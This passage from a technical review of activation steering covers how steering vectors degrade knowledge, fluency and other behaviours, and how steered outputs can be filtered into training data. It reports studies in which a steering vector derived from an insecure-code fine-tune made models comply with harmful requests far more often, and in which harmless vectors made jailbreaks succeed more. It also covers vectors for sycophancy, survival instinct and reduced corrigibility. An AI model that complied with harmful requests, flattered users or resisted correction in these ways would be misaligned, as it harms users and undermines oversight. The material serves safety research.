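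The next step is to fine-tune a copy of the model on perhaps a hundred good demonstrations and test it on questions whose answers the demonstrations don't contain. If the behaviour appears on those questions, the model already had the knowledge and needed only demonstrations. Casademunt and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned the censored Qwen models on unrelated honesty data. If the model improves only on the questions it has seen, it probably needs new knowledge or practice at the skill. If it lacks facts, it can be trained on text that contains them. If it lacks a skill, training on easier versions of the task may help it start learning, as medium-sized star graphs did for Prakash and Buvanesh's model.

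## Side effects on capability, safety and text quality

A steering vector that produces the wanted behaviour may also make the model worse at other things. If researchers steer a deployed model, users experience any decline in its other abilities. If they steer only to collect training examples, they remove the vector afterwards, so a decline matters only when it affects the examples. Training on an honest answer that contains a wrong date or a rambling paragraph would teach the model those faults too.

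### Why adding a vector has costs

The program adds the same vector at every token it steers, including tokens that have nothing to do with the behaviour. For instance, an honesty vector changes the activations at every digit while a model works through a sum. Steering only some tokens helps only if the program picks the right ones. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that one method for steering Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, by 16 percentage points. The method steered tokens on the dishonest side of a boundary, which included neutral tokens. Another method in the same test stayed within about 3 points of the unsteered score.

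The vector also includes any other difference that all the contrast pairs share, such as a difference in length. Adding it can push activations outside the range that the later layers learned to process.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain part of what happens at high strengths with a simplified model. In it, each unit of steering strength changes the score of token $z$ by a fixed amount $M(z)$, up to a constant shared by all tokens. It follows that

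$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(z) = M(z) - \sum_{z'} p_\alpha(z')\,M(z')$$

where $p_\alpha(z)$ is the token's probability at strength $\alpha$. A token becomes more likely as long as its $M$ is above the average, weighted by the current probabilities. As the strength rises, tokens with a high $M$ take over and the average rises with them, so most tokens peak and then decline. Unwanted tokens peak earlier than wanted ones, which leaves a useful range of strengths in between. Beyond that range, the probability collapses onto a few tokens. The peaks come at different strengths for different prompts, so a strength that suits one question may be too high for another.

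The simplified model assumes that each concept has a separate set of tokens, which is not true of honesty. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the predicted patterns in eleven real language models.

### CAA's knowledge test

Panickssery and colleagues tested their vectors on 570 MMLU questions, ten from each subject. They reduced each question to two options and averaged the probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the correct answer, so guessing would score 0.5. The unsteered model scored 0.63. They then added or subtracted each vector at layer 14 with a strength of 1.

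| Vector | Added | Subtracted | Largest loss, as a share of the 0.13 above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with other AI systems | 0.62 | 0.61 | 15% |
| Corrigibility | 0.64 | 0.59 | 31% |
| Hallucination | 0.64 | 0.57 | 46% |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.65 | 0.61 | 15% |
| Survival instinct | 0.65 | 0.59 | 31% |
| Sycophancy | 0.64 | 0.58 | 38% |
| Refusal | 0.59 | 0.64 | 31% |

They conclude that steering does not significantly affect performance, which is defensible. No score changes by more than 0.06, and the average with the vectors added is still 0.63. The scores are probabilities, so a model could give its answers lower probabilities and still choose the same ones. Even if the scores were shares of correct answers, each would have a standard error of about 0.02 with 570 questions, so a single drop of 0.04 could be due to chance.

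However, the losses are large relative to the unsteered model's lead over guessing, which is only 0.13. Subtracting the hallucination vector removes nearly half of that lead. Random variation is also unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because subtraction lowered six of the seven scores. Someone who wants a more honest model would subtract the hallucination and sycophancy vectors, which lowered the score to 0.57 and 0.58 respectively. Someone who wants more refusals would add the refusal vector, which lowered it to 0.59.

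A better test would keep all four of MMLU's options, so that guessing would score 0.25 and the test could measure a larger drop. It would give the steered and unsteered models the same questions, including some that need a written answer, and count how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. It would also use the steering strength planned for generation, since Panickssery and colleagues' published free-form examples use vectors twice as strong as those in the knowledge test.

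### How benefit and damage grow with strength

In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) derive one bound for the wanted behaviour and another for unrelated knowledge. They score a response 1 if it shows the behaviour and −1 if it doesn't, so a model that shows it in a share $p$ of its responses averages $B = 2p - 1$.

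For the behaviour, they assume that steering moves the final layer's activation in a direction that separates wanted from unwanted responses by at least a fixed margin, and that the movement grows in proportion to the steering strength. Then

$$B(\alpha) \;\ge\; \tanh\big(k\alpha + \operatorname{artanh} B_0\big)$$

where $B_0$ is the score without steering and $k$ combines the margin with the size of the movement. In the middle of its range this curve is close to a straight line, and at high strengths it approaches 1.

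For an unrelated question, they assume that the same movement changes the scores of the most likely answers at random. If the unsteered model gives the correct answer with probability $P_0$, the steered model does so with probability

$$P(\alpha) \;\le\; \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)\,c\,\big(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}q^2\alpha^2\big)}$$

where $q$ measures how strongly the noise affects the answer, and $c$, which is at most 1, measures how tight the bound is. The bound is itself only probable. With ten leading candidates for the answer, it holds with a probability of 80%.

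At strengths near zero, the behaviour therefore improves in proportion to the strength, while knowledge declines with its square, so Wolf and colleagues conclude that steering is most efficient at small strengths. They tested this on the base and chat versions of Llama 2 13B with vectors for harmful and racist responses. Fitting the curves gave values of 0.5 to 3 for $k$ and 0.33 to 0.66 for $q$. A strength of 2.5 was enough to turn the average behaviour score from negative to positive, with a loss on MMLU that they considered tolerable.

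For rare behaviours, small strengths are less attractive. Written in terms of $p$, the first bound becomes

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \;\ge\; \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + 2k\alpha$$

where $p_0$ is the base rate. This has the same form as the steering term in Bigelow and colleagues' equation. Take $k=1$, $q=0.5$, $c=1$ and $P_0=0.8$, and treat both bounds as exact:

| Strength | Behaviour with a base rate of 30% | Behaviour with a base rate of 0.01% | Correct answers to unrelated questions |
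|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.01% | 80% |
| 1 | 76% | 0.07% | 78% |
| 2.5 | 98.5% | 1.5% | 69% |
| 3.5 | 99.8% | 9.9% | 61% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 69% | 49% |

At a steering strength of 1, the common behaviour rises from 30% to 76% of responses, and the model's knowledge score falls by only 2 points. The rare behaviour needs a strength of about 3.5 to reach 10% of responses, and at that strength the knowledge score is down 19 points. Wolf and colleagues note that a behaviour the model almost never shows needs stronger steering before its frequency rises steeply, but their experiments do not include a behaviour this rare.

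How strongly to steer depends on how well researchers can detect faulty responses. If errors are equally common in responses with and without the behaviour, about 1% of all responses show the behaviour and are otherwise correct at a strength of 2.5, compared with 34% at a strength of 5. Stronger steering therefore collects good examples faster. But the error rate among responses that show the behaviour also rises from 31% to 51%, so weaker steering is safer when nobody can check the facts.

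Both assumptions have weaknesses. The first bound implies that a high enough strength always produces the behaviour, but real models produce nonsense when steered too hard. The second bound is the same for positive and negative strengths, but CAA's results differ, averaging 0.63 when the vectors are added and 0.60 when they are subtracted. This difference is consistent with the bound, which is only an upper limit, but it suggests that the damage depends on direction and is not just random noise.

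### Capability in newer models

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They used AxBench's 500 concepts but built new contrast pairs, in which one model wrote both responses to the same instruction. Using one model removes the differences in writing style that affected AxBench's own data. They rated how clearly each concept appeared on a scale from 0 to 2, and averaged the losses on eleven measures of fluency, knowledge, reasoning, safety and truthfulness.

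Stronger steering generally caused more damage. In both models, any steering method that made a concept appear more clearly than prompting did also caused a greater average loss on other measures. Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer, token-specific method, which had beaten prompting on AxBench, raised the concept score by 1.30 in the larger model but lowered the eleven other measures by an average of 12% of their range. Difference-of-means vectors and other methods that need no gradient training generally had a worse balance of benefit and damage than trained methods.

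At low strengths, some vectors improved unrelated scores, and reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss. This is further evidence that side effects depend on the vector's direction.

Yang and colleagues also built the vectors from English data and tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows results for the 2B model on 50 concepts. Each score, from 0 to 2, compares the steered or prompted model with the same model given the plain question in the same language.

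| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages | Fluency loss, English | Fluency loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Token-specific strength, all layers | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| RePS vector | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
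| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

The difference-of-means vector worked as well in the other languages as in English, but it damaged relevance and fluency more than twice as much. Checking only whether the behaviour carried over to new prompts would not have revealed this extra damage.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports much smaller losses, with accuracy on MMLU and a trivia test typically changing by less than 5% across several models and behaviours. However, one model scored only 22% on MMLU before steering, which is below chance, so the test could not detect a loss of knowledge in that model. The same vectors made jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training) more likely to succeed, so a stable knowledge score is weak evidence that a vector is safe.

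An average can also hide losses in particular subjects. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests vectors that make models judge an argument by its logic rather than by whether its content is believable. The text remained mostly fluent at the best strengths, about 0.4 to 0.6, but clearly deteriorated from 0.8. On a multilingual version of MMLU, accuracy fell sharply on factual subjects but often held up better on formal logic. This fits the vectors' purpose, since they suppress content and factual questions depend on it. For the same reason, a vector that makes a model admit ignorance needs testing on questions the model can answer.

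### Changes in other behaviours

Steering can change responses in unintended ways even when the text stays fluent. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B towards about 50 behaviours each. They measured the effect on 67 behaviours, using only steering strengths at which the text did not break down. Another language model rated each response from 1 to 4 for every behaviour.

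Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. Most of the variation came from a single pattern, in which the model either gave fuller explanations and took more initiative, or became terse and took less initiative.

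Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Training a model on examples collected by steering towards disclosure might therefore teach it to give short answers as well as honest ones. Among pairs of behaviours where steering towards each one significantly affected the other, between 18% and 26% had effects with opposite signs like these.

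The usual shortcut for predicting side effects is to measure the cosine similarity between two vectors. This can't predict both effects when steering with A strengthens B but steering with B weakens A, because the similarity is the same in both directions. Across all pairs, it explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several variants reached 23%. Steering with a vector that had low similarity to the refusal vector could still change refusal. Ong and colleagues made better predictions by using unsteered text alone to estimate how a vector's effect travels through the later layers. Their method correctly predicted whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour in 68% to 78% of cases, which is useful for deciding what to test but not accurate enough to replace the tests.

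### Harmful compliance

The most serious side effects concern safety. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) shows that a steering vector can have a similar effect.

They fine-tuned a copy of each model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then ran the copy and the original on the same programming requests and averaged the difference between their activations. They added this vector to the original model at a few middle layers, with a strength of 3, while it processed the prompt and generated the first few tokens of its answer. They then tested the steered model on 613 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI benchmarks, on topics unrelated to the code. The table gives the percentage of responses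 that were both harmful and coherent.

| Model | StrongREJECT: original | Fine-tuned | Steered | HEx-PHI: original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 | 0.3 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 26.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 28.7 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 | 4.3 | 32.7 | 62.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
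| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 | 4.3 | 8.0 | 34.0 |

In every model, the vector caused more harmful compliance than the fine-tuning it came from. But a strength of 3 adds three times the average difference between the two models at the steered layers, so this doesn't show that steering is inherently more dangerous. The exact rates are also uncertain. For Qwen3.5-27B on StrongREJECT, the paper reports 23.3% in the main test and 33.5% in a separate comparison of layers, with the same layers and strength.

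The effect depends on the vector. When Cao and colleagues steered with a control vector built from a copy of Qwen3.5-27B fine-tuned on secure code, the model gave no harmful responses on either benchmark, and nearly all its responses were coherent. An honesty vector built from ordinary contrast pairs may therefore not have this effect. However, Cao and colleagues cite work by Xiong and colleagues in which vectors built for harmless purposes, such as making a model write in a fixed data format, made jailbreaks more successful. The benchmarks Cao and colleagues used also measure only compliance with harmful requests, which is narrower than what people usually mean by misalignment.

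High steering strengths can make a model look safe because its text has broken down. When Cao and colleagues steered Qwen3.5-27B at its first 16 layers, the rate of coherent harmful responses rose from 0.3% at a strength of 1 to 37.4% at 2.5. It then fell to 0% at a strength of 5 because the text had become incoherent, with only 4 of 313 responses still coherent.

### Reducing the damage

The simplest remedy is to steer less and add a prompt that also makes the behaviour more likely. In the worked example above, a prompt that multiplies the odds of the rare behaviour by 10 would lower the steering strength needed for a 10% rate from about 3.5 to 2.4. The model would then answer 70% of unrelated questions correctly instead of 61%. This assumes that the effects of the prompt and the steering add on the log-odds scale and that the prompt itself does not lower accuracy.

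Steering fewer tokens can help too. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) compares methods that make a model favour one source of information when its sources conflict. When the vectors were added at every token, the existing methods' best settings made the model collapse on MMLU and write fragments of web addresses. Steering only the last token of the prompt avoided the collapse. A short intervention can still have lasting effects, good or bad, as with Cao and colleagues' vector, which they stopped adding after the first few tokens of the answer.

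Rotating an activation, instead of adding a vector to it, changes the activation's direction without making it longer. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that this largely preserved accuracy on small benchmarks, even when the researchers rotated activations through a full circle. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B, whose accuracy fell over about a third of the circle, perhaps because the rotation also affected another feature.

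Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, instead train the model to tolerate vectors. Their method, KL-then-steer, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim V}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta,v}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $x$ is an ordinary question, $p_0$ is the original unsteered model, and $p_{\theta,v}$ is the model in training with vector $v$ added. For each training batch, the program usually does the following:

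1. It picks a concept, such as crime or anger, and builds a vector from a few sentences about it and a few about harmless subjects, such as tennis.
2. It multiplies the vector by a random positive or negative strength.
3. It adjusts the weights so that the steered predictions move closer to the original ones.

In the remaining batches, it adds no vector, which helps the model keep its normal performance.

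The researchers tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat with a vector that encourages refusal of harmful requests. They measured quality with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions scored by GPT-4, and equated a loss of one point with roughly halving the computing power used in pre-training. The attacks forced the model to continue from the opening of a harmful answer.

| Model | Strength towards refusal | Successful attacks | MT-Bench score |
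|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.5 | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 74% | 4.67 |
| After KL-then-steer | 0 | 90% | 6.63 |
| After KL-then-steer | 0.5 | 88% | 6.43 |
| After KL-then-steer | 0.75 | 74% | 5.17 |

At a strength of 0.5, the training recovered about four fifths of the lost quality, but the vector hardly reduced attacks. At 0.75, the vector did reduce attacks, but the training recovered only about a quarter of the lost quality. Stickland and colleagues' larger main result, a 44% reduction in other jailbreaks with little loss of quality, also relied on fine-tuning the model for safety. When a vector against sycophancy was applied to both models, the same trained model agreed less often with users' wrong suggestions than the original did and answered more questions correctly.

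Prompts had side effects too. Two system prompts with instructions to be cautious lowered the original model's MT-Bench score to 3.54 and 4.44, because the model refused too many harmless requests. Both scores were lower than the model's score with the vector at any strength tested, so researchers need to run the same checks on prompted models.

Training a model to tolerate vectors could also prevent steering from producing the wanted behaviour. The method trains the model to respond to ordinary questions as if no vector were present. The refusal vector still works on jailbreaks because they look unlike the ordinary questions used in training. But if researchers want the model to admit ignorance in reply to ordinary questions, the same training could remove the vector's effect on those questions. They would have to leave such questions out of the training data and check that the vector still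 works on them.

Conditional steering protects only the responses it leaves unsteered, so it can't repair the ones that researchers collect as examples.

### Tests to run at each strength

Researchers can run these tests on the unsteered model, the steered model and the best prompted model:

- Measure the target behaviour on new prompts in the format and language planned for the training examples.
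- Rate coherence and relevance separately from the behaviour, and report how many responses fail, so that broken text doesn't count as safe or honest.
- Ask the same factual and reasoning questions with and without the vector, include some that need written answers, and report the loss as a share of the margin above chance.
- Count how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.
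- Compare response length, thoroughness and a few other traits that the vector should leave alone.
- Repeat the tests with random vectors of the same length, and with the vector reversed, to see whether the damage comes from its direction or from any push of that size.

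## Generating and selecting training examples from a steered model

Once tests have shown which steering strengths leave the model usable, researchers can collect examples by sampling from the steered model. Sampling is easy, and most of the work is deciding which responses to keep. Responses can score highly for the behaviour and still make poor training data, because they may be garbled or repetitive, or may only resemble the behaviour.

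### The procedure

Suppose that the goal is a model that admits when it doesn't know something. Researchers can work through these steps:

1. Hold out prompts for the final test. Split them by topic, not at random, so that the test questions differ from the training ones, and don't use them to build the vector or choose its strength.
2. Pick varied prompts for generation, including questions that the model can answer.
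3. Sample several responses to each prompt at several strengths, with the best available system prompt in place.
4. Sample the same number of responses from the unsteered model, with and without the system prompt, as controls.
5. Score every response for the behaviour and, separately, for coherence.
6. Discard failures and duplicates, and limit how many examples can come from one prompt.
7. Measure the diversity of the whole remaining set, and sample more if it is too uniform.

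Adding a system prompt to a steering vector allows weaker steering. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025), a study of steered summaries, found that a prompt and a vector together gave the strongest control, often at moderate steering strengths. When the vector alone had to overcome a model's safety training, the strengths needed often reduced the summaries to repeated toxic words.

Prompts also differ in how much steering they need. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) labels each response as under-steered, successfully steered or over-steered. In its example, a model is steered to use emojis while explaining machine learning. Under-steering gives plain text, and over-steering gives a long row of emojis. Researchers can use such labels to keep responses from the weakest steering strength that succeeds on each prompt.

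Limiting the number of examples kept from each prompt matters because a vector may work well on only a few prompts. If 2,000 prompts get 12 responses each, and the vector succeeds 20% of the time on 200 of the prompts and 0.2% of the time on the rest, about 523 responses would succeed, and 480 of them would come from those 200 prompts.

The controls show what the vector contributes. If filtering prompted responses gives just as many good examples, researchers can use those examples and drop the vector.

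The judge needs separate questions about behaviour and coherence. While building AxBench, Wu and colleagues found that a judge model asked for one overall rating usually overlooked a missing concept if the response followed the instruction. They also found that asking for an explanation before the score worked much better than asking for the score alone. In the human study in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), raters scored fluency before they saw the instruction or the concept, and could not change the score afterwards.

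A coherence score should also not depend on whether the content is welcome. The rubric in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) gives high marks to offensive text if it is grammatical and relevant. When the target behaviour is honesty, a judge of general quality may mark down "I don't know" as unhelpful. It is also useful to label evasion separately, as Bodin and colleagues did for fluent text that neither refuses a request nor addresses it.

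### Steered examples for training a detector

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, tested whether steered text makes good training data. They trained a classifier to recognise unwanted behaviours, so their results are only indirect evidence about teaching a model to be honest.

They studied hallucination, sycophancy, toxicity and unfaithfulness, which here means contradicting a supplied text or adding claims it doesn't support. For each behaviour, they formed 128 contrast pairs by randomly matching examples with and without it, and computed vectors in four ways:

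- CAA
- CAA with the vector scaled to length one
- the weights of a logistic regression classifier
- a recursive feature machine, which looks for the directions that most affect a trained predictor

They added the vectors at every layer of the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2. The smaller model gave a significantly better balance of success, coherence and diversity in 8 of the 16 combinations of behaviour and method, and the larger model did in 2. They therefore used the smaller model for the main test, though the result may not hold for other model families.

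Each behaviour already had a training set of texts that showed it and texts that didn't. Deshpande and colleagues replaced the texts that showed the behaviour with steered responses, fine-tuned Mistral-7B as a detector to tell the two classes apart, and tested it on unsteered text. For comparison, they trained one detector on the original examples and another on responses to prompts that asked for the behaviour. They had improved these prompts over four to six rounds. The table gives each detector's AUROC (0.5 means guessing).

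| Behaviour | Original examples | Prompted examples | Best steered examples | Steered runs that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

The 28 runs per behaviour come from four methods at seven strengths. The best steered data beat prompted data on three of the four behaviours, but only 29 of the 112 runs did. Deshpande and colleagues also ran 24 tests with the vector at a single layer, all on unfaithfulness, and report that 12 beat prompting, which brings the total to 41 of 136. (Their detailed results seem to show 11, not 12.)

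Comparing the best of 28 steered runs with a single prompted run favours steering. For hallucination, steering's advantage is only 0.002, and it disappears if the best run is chosen by validation score instead of test score. The gains for sycophancy and unfaithfulness remain. The best steered data closed about half of the gap between prompted and original examples for unfaithfulness, and about a fifth for sycophancy.

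The two sets also had different length limits, which could have affected the results. The prompts set a maximum that ranged from two sentences for sycophancy to five for hallucination, while steered responses could run to 256 tokens. The texts without the behaviour came from the original datasets, so a detector could also partly learn to distinguish OLMo's style from that of the datasets. Using unsteered OLMo responses as negative examples would reduce this risk.

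Deshpande and colleagues did not filter individual responses, so every steered response counted as an example of the behaviour, even if it didn't show that behaviour. Filtering might have made more of the runs useful. For unfaithfulness, the steered model was also instructed to give an answer that the text supports, which opposed the vector's intended effect. The researchers didn't test a vector together with a prompt that asked for the behaviour, which was the most promising combination in earlier comparisons. And because prompts could produce examples of all four behaviours, the study doesn't cover a behaviour that prompts rarely produce.

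### Less varied responses at higher strengths

Stronger steering generally made responses show the behaviour more clearly, but training sets with higher success scores tended to produce worse detectors. On unfaithfulness, for example, detectors trained on data from plain CAA scored 0.693 at a strength of 0.4, 0.605 at 0.7 and 0.569 at 1. The last two scores are worse than the score for prompting.

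This is probably partly because the responses became less coherent and more alike. Deshpande and colleagues measured the variety of vocabulary within each response and how far a program could compress the whole set, since repetitive text compresses more. Diversity by the compression measure fell as steering strength rose in seven of the eight combinations of model and behaviour, with correlations as low as −0.93. The variety of vocabulary within single responses declined less, so checking responses one at a time would have missed much of the loss.

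Another of their measures is the share of four-word sequences in a set that are distinct. An eight-word response contains five such sequences, so two responses contain ten. If both open with the same six words, such as "I am not sure about that", three sequences appear twice and the share is 0.7. If the two responses are identical, it is 0.5. When a thousand responses share an opening, a detector can learn the opening instead of the behaviour, and a model trained to imitate the set would probably pick it up as well.

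Stronger steering also mostly shortened responses in the smaller model and lengthened them in the larger one. Researchers should compare the lengths of steered responses with those of the unsteered controls, since length is another easy cue to learn.

### A score for choosing the strength

Training a detector to test every steering strength takes a lot of compute. Deshpande and colleagues instead propose choosing the strength using the harmonic mean of success, coherence and diversity, similar to AxBench's overall score, which is a harmonic mean of different measures.

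Suppose one steering strength scores 0.9 for success, 0.8 for coherence and 0.2 for diversity, and another scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6. The ordinary average is 0.63 for both. The harmonic mean is 0.41 for the first and 0.63 for the second, because a single low score sharply reduces a harmonic mean.

To see whether the score predicts useful data, they correlated several measures with the detector's AUROC over the 28 runs for each behaviour. Diversity in the last row is the share of distinct four-word sequences.

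| Measure | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Unfaithfulness | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success alone | −0.77 | −0.41 | −0.57 | −0.79 |
| Coherence alone | 0.81 | −0.69 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Success and coherence | 0.29 | 0.38 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| Success, coherence and diversity | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.43 |

Choosing the strength with the highest success score would have worked poorly for all four behaviours. Coherence alone was the best guide for three of them but a bad one for sycophancy. The harmonic mean of all three scores correlates positively with AUROC throughout, but only modestly, and even a correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18% of the variation in AUROC. The correlations were stronger, at 0.62 to 0.65, in the single-layer runs, which covered one behaviour and one type of vector. The harmonic mean can therefore help to rule out bad settings, but researchers should still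 try several of the better ones.

The score also depends on which strengths were in the sweep. Before combining the measures, Deshpande and colleagues rescaled each one to give the worst strength 0 and the best 1. If the strongest setting had the lowest coherence, its harmonic mean was therefore zero however readable the text was, and adding a still stronger setting would have changed all the scores.

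Rescaling the success ratings can be misleading when a behaviour is rare. If the average rating rises from 1.0 to 1.1 on a scale of 1 to 5, the best steering strength gets a rescaled score of 1 even though almost no response shows the behaviour. Researchers should therefore also count the usable examples at each strength.

### Synthetic text in eleven languages

Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, used steering to improve training text in eleven languages, mainly to help those with little data, such as Amharic and Maltese. They too trained classifiers, to sort texts by topic or by positive or negative sentiment.

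Their "quality" vector is the average activation on human-written sentences minus the average on machine-translated versions, which they made by translating each sentence through English and Chinese and back to the original language. They also built "language" vectors, each the average activation for the target language minus the average for the other ten. They added the vectors at a layer about 21%, 48% or 74% of the way through two Gemma-2 and two Llama-3.1 models.

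The quality vector gave the most consistent gains at the earliest of these layers. The table shows the resulting classifiers' average F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. The steered scores are the unsteered scores plus the gains that Cegin and colleagues report. The prompts with examples contained five texts in the target language.

| Task and model | No examples | No examples, steered | Five examples | Five examples, steered |
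|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic, Gemma-2-9B | 59.0 | 63.5 | 69.7 | 71.5 |
| Topic, Gemma-2-27B | 60.1 | 61.6 | 69.4 | 70.6 |
| Topic, Llama-3.1-8B | 64.3 | 68.9 | 70.5 | 72.5 |
| Topic, Llama-3.1-70B | 64.8 | 66.7 | 72.3 | 74.9 |
| Sentiment, Gemma-2-9B | 73.6 | 78.3 | 72.1 | 76.3 |
| Sentiment, Gemma-2-27B | 71.6 | 74.7 | 69.9 | 72.8 |
| Sentiment, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1 | 77.9 | 74.9 | 76.2 |
| Sentiment, Llama-3.1-70B | 75.1 | 78.3 | 72.1 | 75.2 |

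Adding the vector raised the average in every row, with or without examples in the prompt. But for topics, prompts with five examples and no steering beat steering without examples in all four models. For sentiment, steering without examples did better than examples without steering, but prompts without examples beat prompts with them even before steering. The vector was therefore useful as an addition to a prompt but could not reliably replace examples.

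Some of the gain from steering may come from selection. For each language and task, Cegin and colleagues used validation results to choose the best of four steering strengths, but they made no such selection for the unsteered baseline. With the selected strengths, early quality steering without examples improved results in 98% of the combinations of language and model, though fewer than half of the gains were statistically significant. With one strength for all languages and both tasks, the share fell to 80%. A fairer control would be the best of four unsteered sets, chosen in the same way.

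The steering strengths ranged from 25 to 100 for Gemma and from 1 to 4 for Llama, even though all the vectors had length one. At the higher strengths, the Llama models often repeated themselves or produced nothing, while Gemma stayed stable at 100. Moderate strengths usually gave the best data, around 50 or 75 for Gemma and 2 or 3 for Llama.

Without examples in the prompt, steering mostly increased diversity, unlike in Deshpande and colleagues' experiments. The difference may come from the target, since a vector towards human writing may increase variety, whereas a vector towards sycophancy pushes every response towards the same kind of agreement. Cegin and colleagues also used the same short prompt for every text with a given label and language, which probably made the unsteered texts repetitive.

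Unusable text can also be diverse, so researchers should measure diversity after filtering. With examples in the prompt, an early language vector raised lexical diversity in Llama-3.1-8B by 43% on average across strengths. At the strengths chosen for training, a judge model's ratings of how well the texts matched their labels fell by 9%.

### What the judge lets through

The filter keeps whatever looks like honesty to the judge. How many of the accepted examples are genuine depends on how common the behaviour was before filtering, as well as on the judge's accuracy. Suppose that a judge accepts 90% of genuine examples, and either 2% or 10% of the others:

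| Genuine examples before filtering | Genuine share of accepted set, 2% wrongly accepted | Genuine share of accepted set, 10% wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31% | 8% |
| 20% | 92% | 69% |

Steering makes genuine examples more common, but a vector may also add phrases such as "to be honest" to responses that are no more honest than before, and the judge is most likely to accept these by mistake. If steering raised the genuine share from 1% to 20% and the rate of wrong acceptance from 2% to 10%, nearly a third of the accepted examples would still be false. When the behaviour is almost absent without steering, the unsteered controls show how often the judge accepts ordinary responses. People have to read a sample of the steered responses to find out how often it wrongly accepts those.

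Model judges are most reliable when the text alone is enough to determine the label. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), GPT-4o classified 250 responses for refusal and agreed with a human annotator on 248. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), which steers another type of language model, reports that its judge agreed with people on 99% of sentiment labels but only 73% of fluency labels.

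Honesty is harder to judge because the text often doesn't show whether a response is honest. Deshpande and colleagues' judge rated hallucination from the prompt and response, without a reference answer, so it could detect errors only from its own knowledge.

Judges also tend to be too lenient. *SLMJury* (2026) found that 60% to 65% of the errors its three best small judges made on mathematics and general reasoning were cases of accepting a wrong answer. Polished writing can make such errors harder to notice. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models taking a Polish legal examination wrote judgments that looked professional but contained serious errors, and automatic grades differed substantially from those of human examiners.

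A stricter threshold only partly solves the problem. The filter in *DKL* (2026) kept only question-and-answer pairs that a judge rated 10 out of 10. It discarded between a quarter and a third of the data, but removed only about 71% of the badly formed pairs that people had identified. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) instead requires a majority of several judge models to agree on each label. Voting removes errors that the judges make independently, but not those they share, such as rating confident prose too highly.

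A high agreement rate can be misleading when a behaviour is uncommon. Bodin and colleagues' judge matched a separate harm classifier on 94.9% of responses to harmful requests. The classifier marked 11.5% of those responses as harmful, so a judge that marked nothing as harmful would have matched it on 88.5%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.74 (1 means perfect agreement).

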